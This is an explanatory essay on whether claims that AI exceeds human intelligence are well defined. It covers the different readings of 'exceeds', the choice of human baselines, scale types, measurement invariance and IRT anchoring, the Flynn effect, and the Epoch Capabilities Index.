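# Is "exceeds human intelligence" a well-defined comparison?

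## What it means to say that an AI exceeds human intelligence

Researchers have compared artificial with human intelligence since the early days of the field, to show progress and give the public some idea of what machines can do. The comparison was easy to state when each program did one thing. A chess program, for example, either beat the world champion or lost. The large language models of 2026 write software, answer legal questions and prove theorems, so saying that one of them exceeds human intelligence is a claim about many abilities at once. The meaning of that claim depends on what the person making it would measure.

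The question has become practical because some developers want to write the comparison into rules. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, of 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where the first limit should sit. To enforce a rule that no AI may exceed people by more than a certain amount, an inspector would need to know which abilities to test, how to combine the results, which people to test for comparison, what test conditions to use, and what unit to express the amount in.

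### Three readings of "exceeds"

On the strictest reading, an AI exceeds a person when it is at least as good at every ability and better at one or more, a relation called dominance. On a looser reading, it exceeds the person when it has a higher composite score, which is a single number that combines weighted results from tests of several abilities.

The remaining reading concerns a latent trait, an ability that researchers can't observe directly and instead infer from answers to many test items. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, explain the idea with a high jumper. An athlete's 85% success rate is not very informative, because it depends on how high the bars were. If we know instead that the athlete can jump two metres, we can predict that they will clear any lower bar and fail at three metres.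 Psychologists look for a measure of ability that works like the two-metre figure. Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist quoted in Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), describes how psychologists came to infer such traits from patterns across multiple tests, and thinks AI evaluation needs a similar method.

In people, the main evidence for one very broad trait is the positive manifold, the pattern in which scores on different mental tests all correlate positively. Someone who does well at vocabulary tends to do better than average at number series and at mentally rotating shapes. A single statistical dimension, the general factor or *g*, accounts for most of this pattern. Psychologists still disagree about what causes the pattern, but whatever the cause, it describes how people differ from one another and does not by itself show how a machine's abilities are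 related.

The invented example below shows how much the results of the three readings can differ. Each test has an average score of 50 among people and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 10. The last column gives each test's factor loading, which is how strongly the test reflects the general factor in people, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Skill | AI | Person | Loading among people |
|---|---|---|---|
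| Factual recall | 95 | 60 | 0.5 |
| Mathematics | 90 | 55 | 0.6 |
| Planning actions | 45 | 65 | 0.7 |
| Keeping track of objects | 30 | 70 | 0.7 |

Under dominance, neither exceeds the other, since each leads on two skills. Under a composite score with equal weights, the AI is ahead by 65 to 62.5. The latent trait favours the person. A standard way to estimate it converts each score into its distance *z* from the human average, in standard deviations, and then gives more weight to the tests with higher loadings λ:

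trait = Σ [λz / (1 − λ²)] ÷ Σ [λ² / (1 − λ²)]

The formula puts the person about 2.1 standard deviations above the human average and the AI about 1.2. So when asked which is more intelligent, we can answer "neither", "the AI" or "the person" from the same eight scores, depending on how we compare them.

The estimate for the AI is suspect, however. With a trait level of 1.2, it should score about 56 on factual recall and 58 on keeping track of objects, but it scores 95 and 30. The person's estimate predicts all four of the person's scores to within eight points. The formula gives a trait level for any four scores, even if the test-taker's abilities do not follow the human pattern, so psychologists check for measurement invariance before they compare groups in this way.

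Composite scores have a different weakness, because they depend on how someone chooses to weight and average the skills. Doubling the weight of planning and object tracking puts the person ahead of the AI by 64 to 56. Keeping the weights equal but replacing the ordinary average with a harmonic mean, which gives low scores more influence, puts the person ahead by 62 to 52. Neither change is odd. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, use the harmonic mean in an economic model of firms because a shortfall in one essential skill holds back the whole product. The Legg-Hutter score is more ambitious, averaging performance over all computable tasks and giving simpler tasks more weight. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use it as an informal guide to what "more intelligent" means, and they accept that the tasks could be restricted to those of human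 interest. That would be another choice of weights, and it could change who comes out ahead.

A composite score doesn't show which abilities a model lacks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% of the way to human-level general intelligence, but reported that their abilities were highly uneven.

### Jagged profiles

The AI in the table has a jagged profile, far above human level in some areas and below it in others. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, traces the phrase to the idea of a jagged boundary between what AI can and cannot do. Prunty and colleagues describe a similar unevenness in real systems, where large language models have vastly broader factual knowledge than any individual, but perception and action in visually complex surroundings remain unreliable. They profiled six AI systems and found larger differences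 between cognitive dimensions than between model families, which suggests that the unevenness is not specific to one developer.

Jaggedness also occurs within a single subject. In August 2026, a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, the mathematician Timothy Gowers called the results extraordinarily impressive. But in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026), he still doubted that the models were better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics, because models that fast would then have produced much more of a flood of results. Gowers expected this description to date quickly, and it has. By 2 December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) had reported dozens of open problems solved by AI or with heavy AI assistance, so the flood has at least begun. These include the Riemann hypothesis, which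 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic resolved on 20 November, working with internal Claude models. Gowers's distinction still holds, because an AI can solve problems that had defeated everyone and still be weaker than some people at another part of the same subject.

Calling an AI's abilities "jagged" treats the human profile as the standard. People would look jagged compared with a machine, since they fail at large-scale arithmetic that any computer does easily. The readings of "exceeds" can disagree only when the two profiles cross, with the AI better at some abilities and the person better at others. An AI that is better than a person at every ability also scores higher on every composite with positive weights and on any trait estimate with positive loadings. The dispute over what "exceeds" means would therefore lose most of its importance if AI systems also overtook people at the abilities where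 AI is weakest.

### Which people, and under what conditions

A claim about human intelligence needs a reference group, and published work uses very different ones. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in AI research, recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience, had at least two of them attempt each task and kept the best attempt. The better of two attempts from the same group ranks, on average, above two-thirds of that group's attempts, so this baseline is higher than the typical expert's performance.

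Small details of how a human baseline is calculated can change it as much as the choice of group. *VISTA* (2026) describes the human study behind ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made of unfamiliar games. The organisers tested 486 members of the general public, with ten newcomers to each game, and set the baseline at an upper median of the number of actions players needed to complete a level. The baseline excludes players who never completed the level, so on a hard level "human performance" means the performance of those who succeeded. *VISTA* also describes Baby Vision, a benchmark whose human figures come from 16 adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree.

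*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, the comparator "human" is ill-defined, and "human-level" is a sociological comparison that cannot serve as a definition. People do differ in these ways, but the objection applies only to claims that don't specify a comparison group. "Better than the median adult with a secondary education on this test" has a clear reference point, even if it doesn't show how the AI compares with surgeons. The objection does apply to a rule about exceeding "people", which is incomplete until someone specifies which people.

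The comparison group can also be people working together. Imas and colleagues imagine coders who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers with the reverse. By the harmonic mean, each of them alone has a competence of 1.8. A coder and a writer together average 5 on both skills, so their joint competence is 5. An AI that scored 4 on both would have more than twice the competence of either worker alone, but less than that of the pair. Genewein and colleagues use one bar based on individuals and another based on groups. Their AGI (artificial general intelligence) performs at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, whereas their ASI (artificial superintelligence) outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. To illustrate the higher bar, they suggest tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.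 They fix the date because people grow more capable as their tools improve, and a group free to use any technology might first build an ASI and then hand it the task.

Whether AI outperforms human experts can depend on the time limit alone. Imas and colleagues collected evidence from 2024 and 2025 in which AI models scored four times as high as human experts in research engineering with a two-hour limit, but half as high on projects of 32 to 48 hours. Both comparisons are sound, but "AI exceeds experts at research engineering" describes only the two-hour result.

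The comparison also depends on the number of attempts. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time has about a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.7¹⁰). A person who solves it 60% of the time does better than the model if each gets one attempt, but worse if the model gets ten and the person still gets one. The extra attempts help only if someone can recognise the correct answer, which is easy for a proof that a computer can check and hard for a business plan.

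*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends the same instructions, response format and tools for people and machines. *TasteVal* also gave its experts fixed computing and time budgets and the same AI coding assistant, after each had spent 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field. Equal conditions are hard to define because a model can take far more steps in an hour than a person can. Good reporting at least lets readers see which conditions the testers chose. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, requires evaluators to state how much time participants in any human baseline had and what resources they could use. For full credit, evaluators must also describe how they motivated participants, because unmotivated people can perform poorly enough to make a model look superhuman.

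### What the numbers allow

Saying how much an AI exceeds human intelligence requires a suitable scale, even after the abilities, people and conditions have been specified. The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales in 1946 by the operations that make sense on them.

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because they show that second place came before third, but not by how many seconds. Such a scale supports the claim that one system is *smarter* than another. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal differences mean equal amounts, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. This allows the claim that A is smarter than B *by as much as* B is smarter than C. It does not allow ratios, because the zero is arbitrary. For example, 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, and in Fahrenheit the same temperatures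 are 68 and 50. A ratio scale, such as length or weight, has a true zero, and only on a ratio scale could one system be *twice as smart* as another.

The difference matters more for some readings of "exceeds" than for others. Suppose the scores in the invented table were only ordinal. Anyone could then relabel the AI's 95 and 90 as 75 and 72, since it would still lead the person on both skills. Its average would fall from 65 to 55.5, below the person's 62.5. A composite verdict of this kind therefore depends on the spacing of the numbers. The dominance verdict would not change, because it uses only the order within each skill.

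A rule can work with an ordinal scale if it sets a fixed ceiling, such as "no system more capable than this one". A rule about how far an AI is ahead of people needs at least an interval scale. Percentages of correct answers do not automatically provide one. As with the high jumper, how much extra ability a rise from 50% to 60% represents depends on how many questions of each difficulty the test contains. A better scale may still be possible. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, point out that people settled many physical units by agreement. They based the metre on the distance between pole and equator and temperature on the freezing and boiling of water, and horsepower came to be used for both mills and light bulbs.

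### Four positions

There are four main positions on whether AI systems and people can share a scale. The first is that a single scale of general ability can rank them all, however uneven their separate skills. The second is that tests made for people do not measure the same thing in AI. Olawale Salaudeen suggested to Stanford HAI that AI behaviour may come from a very different set of traits. The third allows comparisons skill by skill but rejects any overall ranking, unless one mind is at least as good as another at every skill and better at some. The fourth, defended by Romero and colleagues, is that human performance can calibrate a common scale for each ability, with levels that reflect what share of the world's population would succeed.

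## Measurement invariance: when two groups' scores can be compared

Suppose native speakers of English and people still learning the language take the same vocabulary test, and the learners average nine points less. They may have less verbal ability or just less practice with English, and the averages alone do not show which. Hirschfeld and von Brachel explain in *Multiple-group confirmatory factor analysis* that a gap between two groups' averages can come from a difference in the trait itself or in how the trait relates to the scores. Measurement invariance holds when that relation is the same in both groups.

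Psychologists developed the theory of measurement invariance to compare groups of people, such as men and women, or people from different countries or generations. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to AI and treats invariance as a necessary condition for comparing AI systems with people on a test.

### The factor model and Meredith's definition

The theory usually starts from a linear equation for each item, where an item can be a single question or a whole subtest:

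item score = intercept + loading × trait + error

In symbols, this is Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ, where ξ is the latent trait. The intercept α is the score we expect from someone whose trait level is zero, and researchers often put the zero at the average of one group. The loading λ is the number of points by which the expected score rises for each extra unit of the trait. The error ε covers everything else, including luck, tiredness and any skill that only this item requires. If a vocabulary test has an intercept of 50 and a loading of 6, someone one unit above zero scores 56 on average. (Loadings between 0 and 1, like those in the earlier table, are the same quantity with both the score and the trait in standard deviations.)

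Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, adopted a definition that he credited to a 1989 paper by Mellenbergh. Scores are measurement invariant if

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

for every combination of scores x, trait level w and group v that can occur. F is the distribution of the scores. In words, once we know a test-taker's trait level, knowing their group tells us nothing more about how they will score. Meredith proved that this is equivalent to saying that scores and group membership are statistically independent among test-takers with the same trait level.

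The definition allows the groups to differ in the trait by any amount. Average scores alone, whether far apart or equal, are therefore no evidence of whether a test works the same way for both groups. In the vocabulary example, the learners could have more verbal ability than the native speakers and still score lower.

The definition compares test-takers at the same trait level, so researchers can check for invariance only at levels that both groups reach. If every AI system in a sample were abler than every person, researchers would have no people at the AI systems' level to compare them with. They could extend the human equation upwards, but they would be assuming that it holds there. Invariance also depends on how researchers draw the groups. Meredith points out that a test can be invariant between men and women but not be invariant once each sex is split by age. Likewise, invariance between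 people and one developer's models would not guarantee invariance between people and another developer's models.

### Four levels of invariance

Checking whole distributions is difficult, so researchers usually check the parts of the equation one at a time. Each level in the table includes the requirements of the levels above it.

| Level | What must be the same in both groups | What researchers can then compare |
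|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which trait | The general pattern of abilities |
| Metric | The loadings | How the trait relates to other things, such as job performance |
| Scalar | The intercepts | Group averages on the trait |
| Strict | The spread of the errors | The scores of individuals near a cut-off |

Configural invariance requires the same items to reflect the same traits in both groups. If arithmetic scores correlated most strongly with verbal scores in one group and with spatial scores in the other, "verbal ability" would mean different things in the two groups, and it would be unclear what a comparison of their averages was comparing.

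Even with the same pattern, an item can reflect the trait more strongly in one group. Suppose the vocabulary test has a loading of 6 among native speakers and 3 among learners. A 12-point gap then corresponds to two units of the trait between two native speakers, but four between two learners. Metric invariance requires equal loadings, which removes this problem. A one-unit increase in the trait then has the same meaning across groups, according to *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, an analysis of the European Social Survey. Researchers can then ask whether the trait predicts something else equally well in both.

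They still cannot compare averages. Suppose that both groups have a loading of 6, but the intercept is 50 for native speakers and 41 for learners. A learner will then score nine points less than a native speaker with the same ability. An analyst who assumed equal intercepts would mistake those nine points for a difference of 1.5 units in verbal ability. Only scalar invariance rules out this error. *Societal individualism–collectivism and uncertainty avoidance as cultural moderators*, a cross-cultural study of job strain, therefore describes scalar invariance as a prerequisite for comparing average trait levels.

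Correlations cannot reveal a difference in intercepts, because adding nine points to every score in a group leaves the correlations within that group unchanged. Meredith therefore insisted that researchers model the averages as well as the correlations. Likewise, if benchmark scores correlated across AI models as test scores do across people, that would support configural invariance and perhaps metric invariance, but it would not justify comparing the average AI with the average person.

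Psychologists disagree about whether comparisons also need strict invariance, which adds the requirement that error variances be equal across groups. Wu, Li and Zumbo say it is necessary for comparing constructs across groups, and Meredith argued that fairness in hiring and admissions requires it. For example, two applicants from different groups might both have an expected score of 60 on a test that requires 70. If the errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 5 in one group and 10 in the other, the applicants' chances of passing are about 2% and 16%, even though they are equally qualified. But errors of this kind average out over a large group, so scalar invariance is enough for a claim about group averages.

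### How researchers test for it

The standard method is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. Researchers state in advance which items should reflect which trait and fit the equation to both groups at once. They then check how closely the averages, variances and covariances implied by the fitted model match those in the data.

Researchers begin with the configural model, which lets the loadings, intercepts and error variances differ between groups. Next they force the loadings to be equal and fit the model again. If the fit is not much worse, they force the intercepts to be equal too, and finally the error variances. An added constraint cannot improve the raw fit, so they must judge whether it worsens the fit by more than chance would.

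The chi-square statistic measures how badly a model fits the data. Researchers judge it against the model's degrees of freedom, roughly the number of ways the data could have contradicted the model. In an example from Meredith's paper, 86 women and 71 men took 12 cognitive tests at about age 53, and he explained their scores with three broad abilities. When his model allowed men and women of equal ability to differ in their average scores on some tests, it fitted well, with a chi-square of 143 on 129 degrees of freedom. A correct model would fit at least that badly 18% of the time. When he required the three abilities to account for every difference between men's and women's average scores, the chi-square rose to 191 on 137 degrees of freedom, which a correct model would reach only 0.2% of the time.

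The three abilities therefore could not explain all the differences between the men's and women's averages. One of the tests responsible was Information, a test of general knowledge. Meredith thought this was almost certainly because the men in this sample had more education. The extra schooling would have raised their scores on that one test above those of equally able women, much as practice with English raises the native speakers' scores in the vocabulary example.

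With very large samples, the chi-square test is significant even for trivial differences, so many researchers also use indices that depend less on sample size. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better a model fits than one in which all items are unrelated, and its best value is 1. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the degrees of freedom, and its best value is 0. *Measurement invariance across age, gender, ethnicity, and psychopathology*, a study of a questionnaire for children, follows a common rule that a drop in CFI of less than 0.01 is trivial even if the chi-square test is significant. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* uses a similar limit for changes in CFI and a limit of 0.015 for changes in RMSEA, but acknowledges that there is no consensus on the best indices or cut-offs.

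These choices may affect the result. In *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting*, Putnick and Bornstein (2016) reviewed published invariance tests and found that tests that reported indices such as CFI tended to reach higher levels of invariance. This correlation does not show that lenient criteria caused the higher levels, but readers should check which criterion a study used before accepting that two groups are comparable.

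Full invariance is rare, so researchers often settle for partial invariance. If two of ten subtests have different intercepts in the two groups, they let those two differ and use the other eight to compare averages. Putnick and Bornstein found partial invariance in about a third of the tests they reviewed. *WAIS-III measurement invariance* (Anni, Käärik and Mõttus, 2020) cites a rule of thumb that more than half of the items should behave the same way in both groups. The rule is sensible if most items are sound and a few are faulty, but it helps little if almost every item behaves differently.

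### Item response theory and differential item functioning

The linear equation suits subtests with a wide range of scores. It is less suitable for questions marked right or wrong, because a straight line eventually predicts a chance of success above 100% or below zero. Item response theory (IRT) uses an S-shaped curve instead. *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory* (Reise, Widaman and Pugh, 1993) applies both methods to mood ratings from Minnesota and China, and treats them as two ways to establish a common scale.

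The simplest IRT model is the Rasch model:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The chance of success depends only on the difference between them, which is measured in logits. A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and one whose ability is one logit higher has a 73% chance. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 73% chance means odds of about 2.7 to 1. Each extra logit multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7.

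In item response theory, an item that violates invariance shows differential item functioning (DIF), meaning it is easier for one group than for another at equal ability. A higher success rate in one group is not enough to show DIF, since that group may have higher ability, so researchers compare test-takers from the two groups who have the same estimated ability.

DIF is uniform if the item favours the same group by the same number of logits at every ability level, and non-uniform if the advantage changes with ability. The Rasch model can represent only uniform DIF, because all its curves are equally steep. In a slightly richer model, each item has its own steepness, which corresponds to the loading, while its difficulty corresponds to the intercept.

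Meredith argued that apparent bias in an item often comes from a minor ability that the item also requires. A wordy arithmetic problem, for example, needs some reading skill. If two groups are equally good at arithmetic but differ in reading, the problem will be easier for the better readers. This suggests that DIF should be common between people and AI systems with uneven abilities, because the two groups differ so much in the minor abilities that many items require.

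### An example with three items

To estimate two groups' abilities on one scale, researchers need a link between the groups. They usually use an anchor item, which they assume is equally hard for both groups. The choice of anchor can determine the result of the comparison, as a three-item test shows.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty for people | −1 | 0 | 1 | |
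| Person's chance of success | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 1.50 |
| AI's chance of success | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.53 |

For a person with an ability of 0, the Rasch formula gives the chances in the second row. The AI is much better than the person at item 1 and much worse at item 3, but their expected totals are almost equal.

Suppose item 1 is the anchor, so its difficulty is −1 for the AI as well. The AI's 98% chance of success means odds of 49 to 1, whose natural logarithm is about 3.9. Its ability is therefore 3.9 logits above the item's difficulty, at 2.9, which is nearly 3 logits above the person's. If item 3 is the anchor, its difficulty is 1 for both. The AI's 5% chance of success puts its ability 2.9 logits below that, at −1.9, which is nearly 2 logits below the person's. If item 2 is the anchor, the AI and the person have equal ability.

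Each anchor also implies a different account of how hard the remaining items are for the AI:

| Anchor | AI's ability | Item 1's difficulty for the AI | Item 2's difficulty for the AI | Item 3's difficulty for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 2.9 | −1.0 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| Item 2 | 0.0 | −3.9 | 0.0 | 2.9 |
| Item 3 | −1.9 | −5.8 | −1.9 | 1.0 |

All three rows give the same chances of success, so further testing on these items could not show which row is correct. It would only make the figures of 0.98, 0.50 and 0.05 more precise.

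Treating all three items as anchors would avoid the choice, but it fits the data poorly. It puts the AI's ability at about 0.05, almost the same as the person's. An AI with that ability should succeed on the three items 74%, 51% and 28% of the time, which is far from what it does. The data therefore show that at least one item differs in difficulty between the two test-takers, but not which items, if any, are equally hard for both.

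Psychologists who compare human groups usually have many more items. If 27 of 30 items show a gap of about half a logit and three show different gaps, they can reasonably anchor on the 27 and treat the three as faulty. In the three-item example, no two items agree, so there is no majority to anchor on. A longer test would help if most of its items agreed on a single gap between people and AI, but a jagged profile is a reason to expect they would not.

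### A shift that no test can detect

Even complete agreement among the items would leave one problem unsolved. Take an AI with ability θ that faces an item of difficulty b, and add the same constant c to both:

(θ + c) − (b + c) = θ − b

The Rasch formula uses only this difference, so the chance of success does not change. The same holds for every item if we add c to all the difficulties. An AI with two extra logits of ability and an AI that finds every item two logits easier will therefore give the same pattern of answers. The three rows of the table above are an example, since each row is another row with a constant added throughout.

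The factor model has the same gap. Because

α + λξ = (α − λc) + λ(ξ + c),

a change in the intercepts that is proportional to the loadings looks exactly like a change in the trait. Suppose two subtests have loadings of 6 and 3, and something unrelated to the trait raises an AI's scores on them by 12 and 6 points. The analysis will credit the AI with two extra units of the trait and report no bias. The unit of measurement has a similar weakness, because doubling every loading in one group and halving the spread of its trait leaves the expected scores unchanged. Invariance tests can therefore find items that are out of line with the others, but not a change that affects all of them in step.

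Finding every item on a test easier amounts to having more ability only if the advantage extends to all the tasks we care about. An AI might instead do well because its training data included material very like the test. Its advantage would then cover every item on the test but disappear on new problems, whereas a real gain in ability would carry over. Adding newly written items would help to separate these explanations. If the training data explained the advantage, the old items would look too easy for the AI compared with the new ones. But statistics alone could not establish that the new items are the better anchors, and we would choose them because we know something about how the AI was trained.

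When comparing people, researchers usually dismiss the possibility of a common shift because few causes would affect many varied items in the right proportions. AI systems have more possible causes of such a shift. Sühr and colleagues list contamination of training data and sensitivity to small changes in wording among the known problems with benchmarks, and either could affect a whole test. So a report that an AI is two logits above people depends partly on an assumption about anchors that the answers cannot confirm.

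### A human precedent: rising IQ scores

Average scores on intelligence tests rose in many countries during the twentieth century. Psychologists have long debated whether this rise, called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, means that people became more intelligent. The question resembles the one about AI because it compares two groups that took the same tests but learned to think in different circumstances.

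Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, examined gains in test scores with multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, treating people tested in different years as the groups. They had new Dutch data for three tests: the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale from 1967 to 1999, the Differential Aptitude Test from 1984 to 1995, and a children's intelligence test, the RAKIT, from 1982 to 1993. They also reanalysed published results from two other teams. If the tests were invariant, the gains could be attributed to increases in the abilities the tests were meant to measure.

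They concluded that invariance across the generations was untenable. Only some subtests showed uniform bias, so people of equal ability who took the test at different times could expect different scores on those subtests. Suppose most subtest scores rise as much as a half-unit gain in the trait would predict. A subtest with a loading of 6 should then rise by 3 points. If it rises by 9, the other 6 points need another explanation, such as schools giving children more practice with that kind of puzzle.

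A later study, *Comparability of IQ scores over time* (2009), compared 2,173 Estonian students from 1933–36, 1997–98, and 2006. Scores on the Estonian National Intelligence Test rose by 0.79 standard deviations over 72 years, or about 12 points on the usual IQ scale. This test was not strictly invariant either, and the authors concluded that the IQ scores of different generations were not directly comparable.

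When invariance fails, a rise in scores does not reliably measure the rise in ability, which could be smaller or larger, so neither study shows that abilities stayed the same. The same test did not work in quite the same way for Dutch people tested in 1967 and 1999, who had far more in common with each other than either group has with a language model. It is therefore unreasonable to take invariance for granted when comparing people with AI, although only data on AI systems could show that such comparisons fail.

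### What the method needs

Running such a test on people and AI systems would require many test-takers in each group, because researchers estimate loadings from the correlations between items, and correlations from small samples are unreliable. With ten test-takers, a true correlation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.25, so the estimate could come out near zero or near 0.9. With 400 test-takers, the standard error falls to about 0.04. A set of 12 tests has 66 correlations to estimate, and the usual fitting method fails if a group has no more members than there are tests. A single AI can't provide any of these correlations. We can see whether its scores fit the human pattern badly, as they did in the earlier four-skill example, but we can't tell from them what pattern they follow instead.

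Both groups must also answer some of the same items. In IRT the groups can take partly different tests, provided that enough shared items, called anchors, connect them. Each anchor must pose the same problem to both groups. If people see a diagram and a language model reads a written description of it, the two may be solving different problems, so the item is a poor anchor.

Finally, scores must vary within each group. A loading shows how an item's score changes with the trait, so estimating it requires test-takers who perform differently. An item that every AI system gets right and every person gets wrong clearly separates the groups, but provides no information about the loading in either one. It also gives no usable distance in logits, because the logarithm of the odds is infinite at a success rate of 100%.

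Repeating a test with the same AI may not produce enough variation for factor analysis. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) found that a model's responses varied too little, even at settings that made its output more random, unless they assigned it different personas or fixed its first answer. Testing many AI models gives more variation, but it helps only if those models can reasonably count as a population.

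## The view that one scale can rank AI systems and people

Defenders of a single scale for AI systems and people can make three arguments. The first is that AI models' scores on dozens of benchmarks already fit one scale fairly well, and people could take the same benchmarks. The second starts from a mathematical definition of intelligence that applies to any agent. The third is that a scale is worth having if it predicts how test-takers will do on new tasks, even if nobody knows what it measures.

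### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The most developed scale of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculates it from dozens of benchmarks and likens it to an IQ test, since both aim to capture a broad ability that helps with many tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the underlying equation, which resembles the Rasch model but treats a whole benchmark as a single item:

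expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the logistic curve, the S-shaped curve of the Rasch model. With a slope of 1, an AI model whose capability is one unit above the benchmark's difficulty should score 73%, as in the Rasch model. With a slope of 2, it should score 88%. A benchmark has a steep slope when its questions are about equally hard, because AI models then go from failing most of them to passing most of them over a short range of capability.

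Many pairs of AI models have no benchmark in common, so the index compares them through other models. Suppose model X scores 50% and model Y scores 73% on an easy benchmark with a slope of 1. Y is then one unit more capable than X. Y scores 27% on a hard benchmark with the same slope, so that benchmark's difficulty is one unit above Y's capability. If model Z scores 50% on the hard benchmark, Z is one unit more capable than Y and two units more capable than X, even though X and Z have no benchmark in common.

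A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce the observed scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. They left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

As with the Rasch model, the scores do not determine the scale's zero. They do not determine its unit either, so researchers have to choose both. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The two models were 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so one original unit equals about 24 public points.

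A single capability number predicts benchmark scores quite well. Ho and colleagues report that its predictions account for an average of 71% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.71) on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. But several Claude models did better than predicted at coding and worse at GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives that model an overall score of 166, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. A defender of the single scale can reply that people are uneven too, and that psychologists still find a general factor useful. Factor analyses of AI benchmarks test more directly whether one dimension is enough.

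### What a score of 174 means

In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, the highest so far. Six days later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. According to Epoch AI, the record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its estimates for recent leading models have a margin of error of about ±3 points.

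Both fixed points of the ECI scale are AI models, so a score of 174 is not equivalent to an IQ of 174. IQ tests set the human average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so an IQ of 174 would be almost five standard deviations above the average person. In Epoch's table, the model that scores exactly 100 is MPT-30B, an open model from 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* stated that the index had no human baseline and no score that corresponded to AGI.

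The score can be used to compare Claude Fable 5.2 with other AI models. Its score is 24 points higher than GPT-5's, or about one unit on the original scale. On a benchmark with a slope of 1 where GPT-5 gets half marks, we should expect Claude Fable 5.2 to score about 73%, but this calculation doesn't predict what a person would score.

Even the 24 points may not measure a true distance. Epoch treats the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that the spacing comes from the logistic curve, which Epoch chose by convention. Other S-shaped curves can fit the scores just as well and would space the models differently. The order of the models would barely change, since ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks. The ECI is therefore better evidence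 of which model is more capable than of how much more capable it is.

### Placing people on the index

The equation doesn't require the test-taker to be an AI model, so researchers can add people by entering their benchmark scores as if they came from another model. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* did this with published human results. It kept the original scale's units but used a different benchmark to set the zero.

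| Group | Who took the tests | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | Crowd workers and other non-specialists | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | Educated people outside their own field | 1.54 |
| Domain expert | Specialists, mostly at PhD level | 2.54 |
| Committee of domain experts | Experts whose answers were pooled | 2.97 |
| Top performer | Elite individuals | 4.53 |

The domain experts ranked level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, and GPT-5 came between the experts and the committees at 2.81. The order of the human groups looks sensible, but the lab got it only by removing eight of the 38 benchmarks, mainly ones that are easy for people and hard for AI. With all 38 included, the average human ranked above the experts.

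Gaps in the data partly caused this odd result. Crowd workers had mostly taken common-sense tests, on which AI models used to do badly. Experts had mostly taken science tests such as GPQA Diamond, on which people with PhDs in other fields score 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The equation treats a benchmark as difficult if AI models do badly on it, so the crowd workers got a lot of credit for answering questions that almost anyone can answer. When the lab filled in near-certain results, such as experts scoring 100% on tests where average people score above 90%, most expert groups moved back above the average human, though the estimate for the average human was still too high.

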